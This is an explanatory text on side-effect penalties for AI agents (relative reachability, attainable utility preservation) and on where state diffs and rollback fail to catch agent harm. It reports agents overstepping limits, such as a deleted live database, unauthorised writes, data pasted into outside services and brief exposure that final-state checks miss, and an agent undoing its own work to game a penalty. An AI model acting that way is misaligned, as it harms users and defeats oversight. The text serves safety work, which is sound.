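Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Let R(x, s) be γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps from state x to state s and γ is slightly below 1. If s is out of reach, R is 0. Then

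penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

where N is the number of possible states, c is the current state, and b is the baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The sum runs over all states s.

Suppose the only states are "file present" and "file absent", and γ is 0.9. If the agent does nothing, the file is present, so R is 1 for "present" and 0.9 for "absent", which is one deletion away. If the agent permanently deletes the file, R is 0 for "present" and 1 for "absent", so the penalty is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. If the agent instead moves the file to a recycle bin and can restore it in one step, R for "present" is 0.9, and the penalty is (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05.

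Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues in 2020, measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The goals can be arbitrary, and even random ones worked in small tests. In the file example, suppose one goal is to have the file and the other is to have free disk space. If the agent does nothing, their values are 10 and 9. If it permanently deletes the file, the values are 0 and 10, so the penalty is (10 + 1) / 19 = 0.58. If it moves the file to the recycle bin and we count the disk space as free immediately, the values are 9 and 10, so the penalty is (1 + 1) / 19 = 0.11.

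Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, to discourage an agent from acquiring more power than its task needs. In principle, an agent would be penalised for picking up a stronger access token, even before using it.

Both methods can assign too small a penalty to a harmful change that is easy to reverse. If an agent moves the wrong booking, the penalty is small because anyone can move it back in one step. But if nobody notices, the guest may arrive to find no room. The methods can also discourage changes that the user wants. An agent asked to permanently delete a customer's records receives the same penalty as one that does so by mistake, so a penalty with enough weight to prevent the mistake may also stop the agent from carrying out the request.

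The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent may be penalised for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to stop them. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent may have a reason to undo its own work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back because the vase would have broken if the agent had not stepped in. Both groups address this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but this comparison can miss delayed effects unless the calculation also includes predictions of what happens later.

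Exact calculation is impractical for most real systems, since even 20 on/off settings have more than a million combinations. The original tests of both methods used small grid worlds, which are far simpler than an office network. A hotel that can write its frame condition in one line would gain little from either formula, although preferring reversible actions is still sensible.

### Where the comparison with editing fails

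A snapshot of a computer system is nearly always incomplete, whereas two image files contain everything needed to compare their pixels. A state diff of PocketOS's staging environment could have shown no unintended changes even though the live database had been deleted. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their replicas, and VeriHarm-Bench checks only the final state for one specified harm. If an agent opens a private folder to everyone for ten minutes and then restores the setting, the final state looks correct, although somebody may have copied the files.

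Other people also change live systems while an agent is working. If a receptionist cancels booking 13 while the agent moves booking 12, the state diff lists both changes without showing who made them. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this by running each test in a separate environment. A business can instead give the agent its own account and log every change, although the log may list changes made by an automatic rule that the agent triggers under another name.

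Rolling back can undo other people's work when several people share a system. Restoring the whole database to its state before the agent started would also restore the booking that the receptionist cancelled. An agent can also erase someone's work without a rollback, if that person changes a record after the agent reads it and the agent then writes back the full record. A version number on each record prevents this, because the database can reject the agent's update if the number has changed since the agent read the record.

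An agent cannot roll back a sent message. It can send a correction, but the recipient has still read the first message. In SABench, half of the runs with an unauthorised write included one that people outside the organisation could see, such as a reply to the wrong customer. It is safer to hold outgoing messages until the other checks have passed.

An agent can disclose information without changing the system's records. If it pastes a customer list into an outside search service, the state diff of the customer database is empty. SABench excludes actions that only read data, so it would not count an agent opening a confidential file it did not need. A log of what the agent read and which outside services it contacted can help to find a disclosure but cannot undo it.

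Some physical and financial actions are just as final, such as shipping a parcel or paying someone who refuses to return the money. For deletions, a delay like Railway's 48 hours gives people time to reverse a mistake if they notice it. A company that compares its systems every day would find a missing database in time, but one that compares them only on Mondays could easily be too late.
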